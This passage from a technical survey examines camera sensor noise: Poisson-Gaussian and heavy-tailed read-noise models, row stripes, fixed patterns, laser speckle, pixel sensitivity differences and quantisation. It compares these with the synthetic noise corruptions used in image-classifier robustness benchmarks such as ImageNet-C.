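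The theorem describes the distribution of the error at one pixel. It does not imply that the errors at neighbouring pixels, or at the same pixel in successive frames, are unrelated. EMVA assumes this separately and states that its linear camera model does not apply when the assumption fails.

### The Poisson-Gaussian model

Adding the Gaussian to the shot noise gives the Poisson-Gaussian model, for which Alessandro Foi and colleagues published a widely used fitting method in 2008. If $x$ is the mean signal in a raw image, with the dark offset subtracted, the variance of the noise is

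$$\sigma^2(x) = ax + b.$$

This is a shorter form of EMVA's formula for the variance of a stored value. The shot-noise slope $a$ is the system gain $K$, and $b$ is $K^2\sigma_d^2 + 1/12$, where $\sigma_d$ is the dark noise in electrons. An engineer can measure $a$ and $b$ from test pictures.

Shot noise exceeds the other noise when the signal is above $x = b/a$. If rounding is negligible, this crossover is at $\sigma_d^2$ photoelectrons, so dark noise of 5 electrons puts it at 25 photoelectrons. In an 8-bit image with a gain of 0.1 DN per electron, 25 photoelectrons give a pixel value of 2.5, which is almost black. Electronic noise therefore hardly affects a normally exposed picture. Heating this sensor to 85 °C, as in the example above, moves the crossover from 25 to 85 photoelectrons.

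The model remains standard for raw images. *YOND* (2025), a denoising method, describes it as the typical choice, and *RPG-VST* (2026) fits a separate $a$ and $b$ for each colour plane of the sensor. *RPG-VST* also shows that wrong parameters cause an error that varies with brightness. For example, suppose that $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.25, but a simulation halves $b$. The simulated noise then has half the correct variance in black areas and 99% of it at mid-grey, so a check on a grey card would not reveal the mistake.

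*Rawgment* (2022) uses the Gaussian approximation of shot noise to create training images for recognition networks, rather than a newer and more expressive model, because a sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian. This lets the program account for the noise already in a photograph. If the darkened photograph has a noise variance of 4 and the target is 9, the program adds noise with a variance of 5. This is useful in a robustness test because the source images are rarely free of noise.

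### Heavy tails, stripes and colour shifts

The best-known study of where this model fails is by Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*, who extended it in *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021). They recorded frames in a dark room with the lens capped and the shortest possible exposure, so that almost everything in the frames came from the electronics. Their model, often called ELD after their extreme low-light denoising dataset, is

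$$y = K\cdot\text{Poisson}(I) + N_{read} + N_{row} + N_q,$$

where $I$ is the mean number of photoelectrons and $N_q$ is the quantisation error. The other two terms differ from the usual Gaussian.

The read noise $N_{read}$ has heavy tails, meaning that large errors are more common than a Gaussian predicts. Wei and colleagues suggest random telegraph noise, flicker noise and pixels with unusually high dark current as causes. They describe the read noise with the Tukey lambda distribution, which has a parameter that sets how heavy the tails are. The best-fitting value differed between cameras. In one comparison, this distribution fitted the dark frames with an $R^2$ of 0.972, against 0.886 for a Gaussian (1 would be a perfect fit).

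Even a small share of bad pixels can produce heavy tails. Suppose that 99% of the pixels in a one-megapixel image have read noise of 2 electrons and 1% have read noise of 10. The overall standard deviation is 2.2 electrons. In a Gaussian with that standard deviation, about 7 pixels would be off by more than 10 electrons, compared with about 3,200 in the mixture. A test that matches only the variance leaves out nearly all of these isolated bright and dark dots.

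Row noise, $N_{row}$, shifts all the pixels in a row by the same amount and appears as horizontal stripes. Wei and colleagues found the shifts consistent with a Gaussian, so a program can simulate them by drawing one random number per row. In *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications*, Gilroy (2016) traced the stripes in car cameras to electrical noise on the sensor's power supply. These sensors read all the pixels of a row at once, so a fluctuation in the supply affects the whole row. If the fluctuation repeats in step with the rows, every row shifts by the same amount and no stripes appear. Gilroy adds that noise from the surrounding circuits can dominate in a vehicle, so tests of the sensor chip alone may give too favourable a result.

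Stripes can matter even when they barely change the total noise. With independent noise of 5 DN per pixel and row noise of 1 DN, the total standard deviation is 5.1 DN, 2% more than without the stripes. But averaging 100 pixels along a row reduces the independent noise to 0.5 DN and leaves the row noise at 1 DN. A network that combines many pixels to find a faint horizontal edge could respond to the stripe instead. Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018) extended the signal-dependent noise model to correlated errors, including row and column noise and leakage between neighbouring pixels.

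The average error can also differ from zero. In the dark frames, the mean of each colour channel differed from the black level the camera recorded in the file, and the difference varied between channels. An error of 1 DN in a 14-bit raw image is invisible at normal brightness. Brightening the image a hundredfold raises the error to 100 DN, or 0.6% of full scale, which gamma encoding turns into roughly 20 DN in a black area of an 8-bit image. Unequal errors in the three channels therefore give brightened dark pictures a colour cast. Wei and colleagues attribute the offset to dark current. This is uncertain because very short exposures leave little time for dark electrons to collect, and an offset in the electronics would look the same.

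### Patterns that persist from frame to frame

Dark current differs between pixels, typically by 10 to 40% of its average, according to Konnik and Welsh. In the example sensor at 85 °C, this causes a fixed pattern with a standard deviation of 6 to 24 electrons, compared with 7.8 electrons of random noise from the same dark current. At 25 °C, the pattern is at most 0.13 electrons and has no practical effect. Pixels in the same column often share an amplifier, and differences between these amplifiers also cause fixed vertical stripes. Wei and colleagues found these stripes negligible in the cameras they measured.

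Hot pixels have a dark current far above the average. Porter, Kopp and colleagues (2008), in *Dark current measurements in a CMOS imager*, found two kinds in a commercial sensor between 22 and 67 °C. The count rose in proportion to the exposure time in one kind, but in the other it was high and constant for exposures shorter than the frame time, so a faster shutter would not have reduced it.

Fixed patterns make a large difference in video. If random noise has a standard deviation of 8 electrons and the fixed pattern one of 6, averaging 16 frames of a static scene reduces the random part to 2 but leaves the pattern at 6, for a total of 6.3. If a test draws fresh noise for every frame instead, the total after averaging is only 2.5 electrons, so the test is too easy for networks that combine frames.

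### How much the missing parts matter

Wei and colleagues tested their noise model indirectly, reasoning that a more realistic model should produce a better denoiser. They trained the same denoising network several times on clean raw images with artificial noise, using a different noise model each time, and then applied it to real dark photographs from a Sony camera. They measured the result by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by 3 decibels (dB) when the mean squared error halves. The columns give results from the 2021 version for photographs that had to be brightened by factors of 100 and 300.

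| Noise in the training images | PSNR at ×100 (dB) | PSNR at ×300 (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian read noise, Gaussian approximation of shot noise | 40.44 | 32.26 |
| Gaussian read noise, Poisson shot noise | 41.26 | 33.68 |
| Heavy-tailed read noise, Poisson shot noise | 41.64 | 34.56 |
| The same with colour bias | 42.55 | 36.29 |
| The same with row noise | 42.62 | 36.33 |
| The same with quantisation error | 42.75 | 36.46 |
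| Real noise from pairs of photographs | 42.76 | 36.48 |

The full model did as well as real noise. Its lead over the all-Gaussian version grew from 2.3 dB to 4.2 dB as the pictures got darker, and adding colour bias gave the largest single gain. Adding row noise gave almost none, but PSNR averages squared error over pixels and so gives little weight to faint stripes. The small gain is therefore weak evidence that a recognition network would be unaffected by them.

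Results from other cameras are more mixed. Wei and colleagues compared the full model with the all-Gaussian one on four cameras in the 2020 version, which had no colour bias. The full model's PSNR was higher by 2.9 and 4.4 dB at the Sony's two light levels, but the all-Gaussian model had the higher PSNR in three of the four comparisons on the two Canons. After they added colour bias in 2021, the full model did better on all four cameras, though by only 0.3 to 1.1 dB on the Canons. A detailed model may therefore fail to beat a simple one if it leaves out an effect that matters on the camera in question.

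Wei and colleagues also passed the denoised photographs to standard vision networks. The object detector YOLOv5 found an average of 1.55 objects per image in the noisy photographs, 3.17 after denoising by the network trained on the simple, all-Gaussian noise model, 3.43 after denoising by the one trained on the full model, and 4.23 in the long-exposure references. The simple model thus gave about 86% of the full model's increase in detected objects, although these counts don't show whether the detections were correct. The choice of noise model mattered more for optical flow, the estimation of motion between two frames, where the error fell from 22.4 to 14.6 with the simple model and to 8.5 with the full one.

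Later work differs on which details to keep. *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* (2021) confirmed that ELD beats the Poisson-Gaussian model in extreme low light, but pointed out that a formula produces only the effects its designers included. The paper instead takes the signal-independent noise from real dark frames, and its denoiser removed fixed patterns that nobody had modelled. Zou and Fu (2022), in *Estimating Fine-Grained Noise Model via Contrastive Learning*, kept row noise and colour bias but returned to a Gaussian for read noise. Their network estimates the parameters from a single noisy image, which is useful when the camera is not available. For a robustness test, recorded dark frames are probably the simpler way to include stripes and hot pixels, as long as the gain, exposure and temperature match the conditions being tested.

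### ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise in digital numbers

ImageNet-C adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 of full scale at severity 1 and 0.38 at severity 5, or about 20 and 97 DN on the 8-bit scale. The noise is equally strong in black and white areas until the program clips the pixel values. In black areas, clipping sets negative values to zero, which raises the average to 8 DN at severity 1 and 39 DN at severity 5, so black turns dark grey.

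Rodríguez-Rodríguez and colleagues derived gains of 0.01 to 0.1 DN per electron from datasheets. At these gains, read noise of 5 electrons is 0.05 to 0.5 DN, and any sensor with less than 10 electrons of read noise stays below 1 DN. Even at 85 °C, the total of 9.2 electrons in the first table is at most about 0.9 DN. The benchmark's mildest setting is therefore more than 20 times as strong as the signal-independent noise of an ordinary exposure.

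Brightening a dark photograph a hundredfold raises read noise from 0.5 DN to 50 DN, in the middle of ImageNet-C's range. Such brightening is extreme, but Wei and colleagues' test photographs needed it. Shot noise also grows, because white corresponds to only about 25 photoelectrons. The total standard deviation is therefore 50 DN in black areas, 61 DN at mid-grey and 71 DN in white areas. The benchmark's Gaussian noise has a plausible strength here, but it does not increase with brightness as the camera's noise does.

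On a sensor with less read noise, the constant Gaussian is a worse match. *ViDeNN* (Claus and van Gemert, 2019) gives a noise formula for a Sony sensor with an analogue gain of up to 64 and a digital gain of up to 32. The printed constants make physical sense only if they are multiples of $10^{-4}$ and the read-noise term is a variance. The read noise is then 0.06 DN on the 8-bit scale when both gains are 1, about 2 DN at full analogue gain, and 66 DN when both gains are at their maximum. It reaches severity 1 at a total gain of about 630 and never reaches severity 5. At a gain of 630, white corresponds to 12 photoelectrons, and shot noise at mid-grey is about 52 DN, compared with 20 DN of read noise. Read noise exceeds shot noise only in the darkest parts of the picture, so Gaussian noise alone describes this sensor poorly at any gain.

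Cameras produce noise as strong as the benchmark's only in extreme low light, where Wei and colleagues found the largest departures from independent Gaussian noise. A network's score on the benchmark's Gaussian noise, like its score on shot noise, is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in daylight. The score is incomplete evidence even for night pictures, because real ones also have stripes, outliers and colour shifts.

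## Speckle and other noise proportional to the signal

In optics, speckle is the grain that appears when laser light falls on a rough surface. In robustness tests, the word means any noise whose standard deviation is proportional to the pixel value. An ordinary camera in daylight shows almost no optical speckle. Its pixels do differ slightly in sensitivity, which causes an error proportional to the signal, but this error is far weaker than the noise in the usual tests and stays the same from frame to frame.

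### Interference at a rough surface

*Speckle phenomena in optics* (Goodman, 2020) dates the name "speckle" to the early 1960s, when researchers using the first commercial continuous-wave lasers saw a fine, high-contrast grain wherever the beam hit paper or a laboratory wall. Most surfaces are rough on the scale of a wavelength of light, so each facet returns a wave with its own delay. Intensity is the square of the combined wave's amplitude, so two waves of amplitude 1 give an intensity of 4 if they arrive in step and 0 if exactly out of step.

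A point on the sensor receives waves from $N$ facets. If wave $k$ has amplitude $a_k$ and phase $\phi_k$, their sum is

$$A = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k e^{i\phi_k}.$$

If the phases are independent and spread evenly over the full circle, the real part $R$ and the imaginary part $Q$ both average zero. By the central limit theorem, each approaches a Gaussian with the same variance $s^2$. The intensity is $I = R^2 + Q^2$, so it exceeds a value $t$ when the point $(R, Q)$ lies outside a circle of radius $\sqrt{t}$. The probability of this is

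$$P(I > t) = \int_{\sqrt{t}}^{\infty} \frac{r}{s^2}\,e^{-r^2/2s^2}\,dr = e^{-t/2s^2}.$$

This is an exponential distribution with mean $\mu = 2s^2$. *Ad-hoc control of scattering for adaptive opaque lenses* (2017) gives the mean of $I^2$ as $2\mu^2$, so the variance is $2\mu^2 - \mu^2 = \mu^2$ and the standard deviation equals the mean. On an evenly lit wall, about 63% of points are darker than average, nearly 10% have less than a tenth of the average intensity, and 5% have more than three times the average.

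Adding more facets does not smooth the pattern. The sensor measures the intensity of the summed waves, so a thousand facets give the same exponential distribution as a million. Optical engineers call this speckle fully developed. Goodman (2022), in *Simulating Speckle with Mathematica*, reserves the term for surfaces that shift the phase by at least a full cycle. Smaller shifts give weaker, partially developed speckle.

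Goodman also stresses that the speckle pattern is fixed for a given surface. The randomness comes from the surface's unknown shape, so a fixed laser camera that photographs the same wall twice records the same speckle both times. Averaging the two pictures reduces shot noise and read noise but not the speckle.

### Averaging independent patterns

The contrast of a speckle pattern is its standard deviation divided by its mean, which is 1 for fully developed speckle. If a sensor averages the intensities of $L$ independent patterns of equal strength, the variance falls to $\mu^2/L$ and the contrast to $1/\sqrt{L}$. The recorded value is then $y = x \cdot m$, where $x$ is the value without speckle and $m$ follows a gamma distribution with mean 1, whose density *SAR Image Despeckling by Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives as

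$$p(m) = \frac{L^L}{\Gamma(L)}\,m^{L-1}e^{-Lm}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. For $L = 1$, the formula reduces to the exponential distribution. The formula also approximates the intensity distribution of partly coherent light. *Statistical Analysis of X-ray Speckle at the NSLS* fitted it to measured intensities with $L$ as an adjustable parameter, although the fitted curve peaked at a slightly higher intensity than the data.

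Daylight and lamp light contain many wavelengths and reach a surface from many directions. Each wavelength and direction produces its own speckle pattern, and the patterns add up within one exposure. Adding ten thousand independent patterns reduces the speckle contrast to 1%, which is below the shot noise of most pictures.

Speckle matters in cameras that supply their own laser light. These include some depth cameras, which measure distance from the returning light, and gated cameras, which fire a laser pulse and open the shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. The speckle model describes recorded brightness, so applying it to a finished depth map would not simulate the distance errors that speckle causes, which depend on how the camera calculates distance.

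Speckle also appears in medical ultrasound and in synthetic-aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path. Radar engineers call the averaged patterns "looks". *Deep Learning Methods For Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Despeckling* (2020) notes that averaging $L$ looks coarsens the image's resolution in proportion to $L$. The same overview shows that farmland produces fully developed speckle, but that the model fails in built-up areas, where a few strong reflectors outweigh all the other echoes and appear bright and nearly noiseless. A test that applied speckle equally everywhere would make these reflectors too noisy.

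When a laser lights the scene, the image contains both speckle and shot noise. *High Contrast X-ray Speckle from Atomic-Scale Order in Liquids and Glasses* (2012) gives the relative variance of the count as $1/L + 1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the mean number of photons detected. With $L = 25$, a pixel has an SNR of 4.5 at 100 photons and 5.0 at 10,000, so a stronger laser would barely improve the SNR.

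### The test formula and ImageNet-C's settings

The usual test formula is $y = x + x \cdot n$, where $n$ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. The settings in the table come from YAMLE, a Python machine-learning library that contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code. Each value of $c$ gives the same contrast as averaging $L = 1/c^2$ speckle patterns.

| Severity | $c$ | Equivalent $L$ | Standard deviation at mid-grey (DN) | Negative values before clipping |
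|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 44 | 19 | almost none |
| 2 | 0.20 | 25 | 26 | almost none |
| 3 | 0.35 | 8.2 | 45 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 4.9 | 58 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.8 | 77 | 4.8% |

These values apply to full-size images. For images of 32 pixels or less, YAMLE uses 0.06 to 0.20, so severity 5 on a small image is as strong as severity 2 on a large one.

The conversion to $L$ matches the contrast of real speckle but not the shape of its distribution. Real speckle is never negative and has a long tail of bright values, whereas the Gaussian is symmetric, so the test produces far too many nearly black pixels and too few very bright ones. With three averaged patterns, for example, the Gaussian puts 6% of pixels below a tenth of their correct value, compared with 0.4% for real speckle of equal contrast. It puts 0.03% above three times their correct value, compared with 0.6% for real speckle.

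Clipping changes the distribution again. At severity 5, nearly 5% of values become black, even in white areas. Half of the values in a white area exceed 255 before clipping, and reducing them to 255 lowers the area's average to about 197 DN at severity 5 and 240 DN at severity 1.

The numbers in the table also hold only if pixel values are proportional to the light, but ImageNet's photographs are gamma-encoded. Encoding raises the light to a power of roughly 1/2.2, which divides small relative errors by 2.2. So an error of 15% in the finished image corresponds to about 33% in the light, or $L \approx 9$ instead of 44. Fully developed speckle has a relative standard deviation of about 48% after encoding. Severity 4 is close to this, and severity 5 exceeds it.

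Other programs use the same name for different noise. The R function documented in *speckle noise* draws $n$ from a uniform distribution with a default variance of 0.04. At that default, the noise has the same standard deviation as severity 2 but never changes a value by more than 35%. A test report should therefore give the formula and the value of $c$ as well as the name.

### Grain size

The benchmark's code draws a new random number for each colour channel of every pixel, which produces fine, coloured dots. The size of real speckle grains depends on the optics. For a distant scene, the grain size is roughly 2.4 times the wavelength times the lens's f-number (its focal length divided by its aperture diameter). With an 850-nanometre infrared laser, this is about 4 micrometres at f/2 and 16 micrometres at f/8. On a sensor with 4-micrometre pixels, a grain would be about one pixel wide at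 f/2 and four at f/8.

Grain size also affects the distribution of pixel values. *Noise in laser speckle correlation and imaging techniques* (2010) distinguishes two extremes. If grains are much smaller than a pixel, neighbouring pixels are independent, but each pixel averages several grains, so its values no longer follow an exponential distribution. If grains are at least as large as a pixel, the values approach the exponential distribution, but neighbouring pixels become correlated. An image with both full contrast and completely independent neighbouring pixels is therefore unrealistic. Similarly, radar models often ignore the correlation that image formation introduces between pixels, according to *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imaging* (2022).

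Large speckle grains are harder for a network to average away. In a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, independent noise with a contrast of 0.6 leaves an error of 6% in the average brightness. If each grain covers 4 by 4 pixels, the patch contains about six independent grains and the error is about 24%. A network that finds large shapes by combining many pixels could pass the standard speckle test and still fail on a laser-lit image whose speckle has the same contrast.

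Goodman simulates grains by following the light through a lens. The program gives each point of the object a random phase, takes the Fourier transform (which separates the wave into its spatial frequencies), and keeps only the frequencies that fit through the aperture. It then transforms back and squares the amplitude. A smaller aperture removes more high frequencies, which makes the grains larger. For fully developed speckle, this procedure gives both the exponential distribution and the correlation between neighbours. Averaging several runs with new phases gives any desired $L$.

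### Differences in sensitivity between pixels

The main proportional error of an ordinary camera is photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), the variation in sensitivity from one pixel to the next. Pixel $i$ records

$$y_i = x_i(1 + k_i),$$

where $k_i$ is a small constant that belongs to that pixel. Konnik and Welsh's typical spread of 1 to 2% corresponds to 1.3 to 2.6 DN at mid-grey. ImageNet-C's mildest speckle setting, at 15%, is 7.5 to 15 times as strong.

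The constants come from small manufacturing differences between pixels, so they last as long as the chip. Their pattern is stable and distinctive enough for forensic investigators to match a photograph to the camera that took it. Makers of high-end and measuring cameras often reduce the pattern by photographing an even light source and storing a correction factor for each pixel.

To simulate PRNU, a program should draw one map of $k_i$ values for each simulated camera and apply it to the same pixels in every frame, even when the scene moves. Laser speckle, by contrast, comes from the surface and changes when the camera or the object moves. Drawing a new PRNU map for each frame makes the test too easy for networks that combine frames, as it does with fixed differences in offset. It doesn't change the average difficulty for networks that process one image at a time.

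A 1% spread equals the shot noise at 10,000 photoelectrons, and a 2% spread equals it at 2,500. Above these levels, more light increases the SNR across an evenly lit area only slightly. Unless the camera corrects the pattern, the SNR cannot exceed 100 with a 1% spread or 50 with a 2% spread.

### What a speckle test can show

Additive, shot and multiplicative noise differ in how they depend on brightness. In the table, all three have a standard deviation of 10 DN at a pixel value of 128. The SNR is in brackets.

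| Noise | Pixel value 32 | Pixel value 128 | Pixel value 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (Gaussian) | 10 DN (3.2) | 10 DN (12.8) | 10 DN (20) |
| Shot | 5 DN (6.4) | 10 DN (12.8) | 12.5 DN (16) |
| Multiplicative | 2.5 DN (12.8) | 10 DN (12.8) | 15.6 DN (12.8) |

Multiplicative noise gives shadows and highlights the same SNR, so it imitates dim light poorly, since dim light affects the shadows most. It also does not fit most electronic faults. *RoHOI* (Wen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for recognising what people are doing with objects, lists speckle among the artefacts of sensors, compression and transmission. But optical speckle is in the light before it reaches the sensor, and PRNU, a sensor effect, is much weaker than the usual speckle settings. Hendrycks and Dietterich avoid this problem by describing their speckle only as noise that tends to be larger where the image is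 brighter.

In their results, AlexNet misclassifies 84.5% of images with speckle, averaged over the five severity levels, compared with 88.6% for Gaussian noise and 89.4% for shot noise. The noise strengths differ, so the lower error rate for speckle doesn't show that networks tolerate multiplicative noise better. At severity 5, the standard deviation at mid-grey is 77 DN for speckle, 97 DN for Gaussian noise and 104 DN for shot noise.

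A fairer comparison would give each type of noise the same mean squared error in every image. If a network then loses more accuracy under speckle than under Gaussian noise, it probably depends more on detail in bright areas than in dark ones. This could be useful to know about a detector that reads white road markings, for instance, even though no daylight camera produces speckle. Speckle can also be used for its original purpose in ImageNet-C, which was to tune a network before the final test. It is no longer an independent check if the developers train on it, as Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) did in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* to improve robustness to other corruptions.

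## Quantisation error, transmission faults and defective pixels

A camera converts each pixel's voltage to an integer and sends it to the network. Rounding adds a small error to every pixel. Faults in memory, cables or the pixels themselves change a few values by a large amount and leave most untouched. Noise tests usually imitate rounding error with uniform noise and faults with salt-and-pepper noise, but neither imitation is accurate in all conditions.

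### How a converter rounds a voltage

One common design, the successive-approximation converter, finds the bits of the digital number one at a time, starting with the largest. Suppose a 3-bit converter covers 0 to 1 volt and receives 0.66 volts. It first compares this voltage with 0.5 volts. The voltage is higher, so the first bit is 1. The next comparison is with 0.75 volts. The voltage is lower, so the second bit is 0. The last comparison is with 0.625 volts, and the voltage is higher, so the third bit is 1. The result is binary 101, or 5, which means the voltage is between 0.625 and 0.75 volts. Each further comparison would halve this interval.

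If the number stands for the middle of its interval, the error $e$ is at most half a step either way. For a step of size $q$, and if all errors in this range are equally likely, the variance is

$$\sigma_q^2 = \frac{1}{q}\int_{-q/2}^{q/2} e^2\,de = \frac{q^2}{12},$$

so the standard deviation is about 0.29 steps. In an 8-bit image the step is 1 DN and the error is 0.29 DN. A 4-bit image has 16 levels. Spread over the scale from 0 to 255, they lie 17 DN apart, and the error is 4.9 DN.

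| Bits per channel | Levels | Step (DN) | Standard deviation of the error (DN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 64 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 8.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 17 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 36 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 85 | 24.5 |

The formula requires that the values spread evenly across each step and stay within the converter's range. A textured daylight photograph at 8 bits meets both conditions. The formula also assumes rounding to the nearest level. Many programs instead drop the lower bits, which always rounds down. This adds an average error of about half a step and doubles the root mean square error.

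Rounding is a minor source of error in an ordinary camera. At 12 bits and a gain of 0.25 DN per electron, it amounts to 1.2 electrons, compared with 5 electrons of dark noise in the earlier example. Rounding matters more when software brightens a dark image, because a 12-bit image brightened a hundredfold has only about 41 levels between black and white.

### Bands in smooth areas

In an image of a dark wall, brightness might rise smoothly from 5 to 30 DN over 250 pixels. At 4 bits, the nearest available levels are 0, 17 and 34 DN. The first 35 pixels become 0, the next 170 become 17 and the last 45 become 34. The image now contains two sharp edges of 17 DN where neighbouring pixels previously differed by 0.1 DN.

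The error in the middle band falls steadily from +8.5 to −8.5 DN. Its standard deviation is 4.9 DN, as the formula predicts, but neighbouring pixels have almost the same error. Averaging a patch of 10 by 10 pixels would reduce independent uniform noise from 4.9 to 0.5 DN, but would barely reduce the error of a band. In a completely even area, the error has no spread. If the wall is 3 DN everywhere, every pixel becomes 0 and has an error of −3 DN.

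Uniform noise is therefore the wrong substitute for rounding in smooth areas. It adds fine grain, whereas rounding removes faint texture and adds false contours. The difference is most visible in the shadows of a well-exposed picture, where a quantisation step is large relative to the signal and the sensor's noise is low.

### Sensor noise as dither

Noise present before rounding can prevent bands. A signal of 10.3 DN without noise always becomes 10, and averaging cannot recover the missing 0.3. With Gaussian noise of 0.5 DN, the stored value is 9 about 5% of the time, 10 about 60%, 11 about 34% and 12 about 1%, and the average is 10.3. Engineers call such noise dither and sometimes add it on purpose.

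Noise of half a quantisation step is enough to prevent banding, because the average stored value differs from the true signal by at most about 0.002 steps. With noise of 0.2 steps, the difference can reach 0.14 steps, and without noise it can reach 0.5. The 12-bit camera in the example has dark noise of 1.25 DN, so its raw images show no bands, even after strong brightening. A quieter sensor with 2 electrons of noise and a gain of 0.1 DN per electron has 0.2 DN of noise and could show bands.

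An engineer can use the same rule to decide when uniform noise is an acceptable substitute. At 4 bits, half a step is 8.5 DN. A normally exposed picture has only about 1 to 4 DN of shot noise at mid-grey, so reducing it to 4 bits produces bands. A brightened night picture with 20 DN of noise has enough for rounding to behave like an independent error of 4.9 DN, which raises the total only from 20 to 20.6 DN.

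A simulation should therefore add the sensor's noise before it reduces the bit depth. If it reduces the bit depth first, bands form and the noise only covers them. A camera that removes noise before its final rounding also removes the dither, which is one reason clear skies in heavily processed photographs can show contours.

### Clipping at black and white

Rounding error never exceeds half a step, but clipping error has no such limit because it grows with the signal beyond the end of the converter's scale. In the 12-bit example, the scale ends at about 16,000 electrons. A sunlit wall that releases 20,000 electrons in a pixel and a lamp that would release 160,000, if the pixel could hold them, both produce an output of 4,095. Extra bits make the steps finer but do not recover the difference between the wall and the lamp.

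Clipping also removes noise. A fully saturated area reads 4,095 in every pixel and every frame, so its variance is zero, although shot noise would be strongest there. A test that adds noise to a finished photograph often puts random dark specks into a white sky that would be even in a real picture. To simulate overexposure, a program should multiply the light by the exposure factor, draw the noise and only then clip.

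Colours change too, because the three channels reach their maximum at different exposures. A red brake light can turn yellowish or white when the red channel is at its maximum and the other two continue to rise.

Cameras add a small positive offset before conversion, which prevents most negative errors in dark areas from being clipped to zero. If a program leaves out the offset, clipping raises the mean of zero-centred Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.25 DN from 0 to 0.5 DN. Brightening the image a hundredfold increases this shift to 50 DN on the raw scale.

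### Added uniform noise or fewer bits

An engineer can test the effect of coarse quantisation by rounding the pixel values of the test images. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposes bit reduction as a defence against adversarial perturbations. To reduce an image to $i$ bits, its method scales pixel values to between 0 and 1, multiplies them by $2^i - 1$, rounds to integers and divides by the same number. The rounding involves no randomness, so a test on a fixed set of images gives the same score every time.

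Simulating quantisation by adding uniform noise is reasonable when the steps are very fine. Cui and colleagues do this in their training images to imitate 12-, 14- and 16-bit converters. At 12 bits the error is about 0.02 DN on the 8-bit scale, so the choice between adding noise and rounding can hardly matter.

Strong uniform noise is a poor model of converter error. Uniform noise with a range of ±22.5 DN has a standard deviation of 13 DN. Rounding causes an error of this size only if the steps are 45 DN wide, which leaves between six and seven levels, or under 3 bits. Even then, rounding would produce bands instead of grain. A test with such strong noise measures general tolerance of noise. It probably duplicates a Gaussian test with the same standard deviation, because a network's first layer sums many pixels and the sum of even four uniform errors is close to Gaussian.

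### How few bits networks need

The main reason to reduce bit depth is to save energy. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson, 2017) reports that each additional bit roughly doubles the energy a typical linear converter uses. Lower bit depths also reduce the amount of data to transmit.

Reducing finished images to 4 or 5 bits per channel lowers classification accuracy only slightly, even for networks that have never trained on such images. In *Feature Squeezing*, a MobileNet classifier scored 69.7% on ImageNet photographs at 8 bits, 69.4% at 5 and 68.0% at 4. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a DenseNet classifier scored 94.8% at 8 bits, 94.6% at 5 and 93.1% at 4. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.3% at 1 bit, because most of the pixels are already close to black or white.

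Rounding can also enlarge a small difference, as an attack described in the same work shows. With one bit, 0.49 becomes black and 0.51 becomes white, so an attacker can hide a full-contrast picture in an image that looks evenly grey. The same effect occurs by accident at the edge of a band, where nearly equal values round to different levels.

Training at the lower bit depth helps further. Wu, Isikdogan and colleagues (2019), in *VisionISP*, trained an object detector from scratch on KITTI driving images at each depth. Its mAP was 0.778 at 8 bits, 0.772 at 4 and 0.694 at 2. They then added two simple operations before the bit reduction, a trainable brightness curve and a filter that amplifies each pixel's difference from its local average. These made faint details more likely to cross a quantisation step, and the 2-bit score rose to 0.791, close to the 0.801 that the same operations gave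 at 8 bits. Some of the tolerance at 4 bits may come from noise in the KITTI images acting as dither. Wischow and colleagues estimated this noise at up to about 5 DN, or 0.3 of a 4-bit step, so a detector for a less noisy camera might lose more accuracy at that depth. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RawVLA*, reduced the bit depth of the finished images given to robot-control policies, which also stayed stable down to three bits.

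Raw images need more care because their values are proportional to the light. A pixel value of 128 in a finished 8-bit image corresponds to only about 22% of the maximum light. On a 4-bit linear scale, everything darker than this shares four of the 16 levels, and everything below a finished value of about 54 becomes black. Gamma encoding avoids this problem by using finer steps in the shadows. At a finished value of 10, one step corresponds to about 1/5,600 of the maximum light, which is finer than a step of a 12-bit linear converter.

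A logarithmic converter has a similar effect, since each of its levels is a fixed multiple of the one before. Buckler and colleagues compared linear and logarithmic converters on eight vision tasks, five of which used neural networks. They turned existing photographs back into approximate raw images, simulated the converter to produce new training and test images, and retrained each network. The logarithmic converter did better on every task at equal bit depth. For one classical method of estimating motion, two logarithmic bits gave a lower error (0.38) than eight linear bits (0.54).

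All eight tasks tolerated a reduction to 5-bit logarithmic quantisation. The error of a ResNet-20 classifier, for example, rose from 8.2% at 8 bits to 8.4% at 5. This difference could be chance, since the error of a face-recognition network that Buckler and colleagues trained ten times on identical data ranged from 8.2% to 10.4%. Their source photographs had 8 bits, so they could not simulate anything finer. The proposal to replace a 12-bit linear converter with a 5-bit logarithmic one therefore goes somewhat beyond what they measured.

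*RAWDet-7* (Fatima, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) trained three object detectors on about 25,000 real raw images from five sensors, reduced to 4, 6 or 8 bits. All three performed worst with linear quantisation to 4 bits. Applying a logarithm before rounding, or a power curve whose exponent the network learned, raised their performance to about the level of detectors trained on finished images.

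They also tested a large detector, MM-Grounding-DINO, without changing its weights. Its average precision on finished images was 0.215, where a detection counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 0.5.

| Bits | Linear | Logarithmic | Logarithmic with learned exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.138 | 0.161 |
| 6 | 0.081 | 0.182 | 0.230 |
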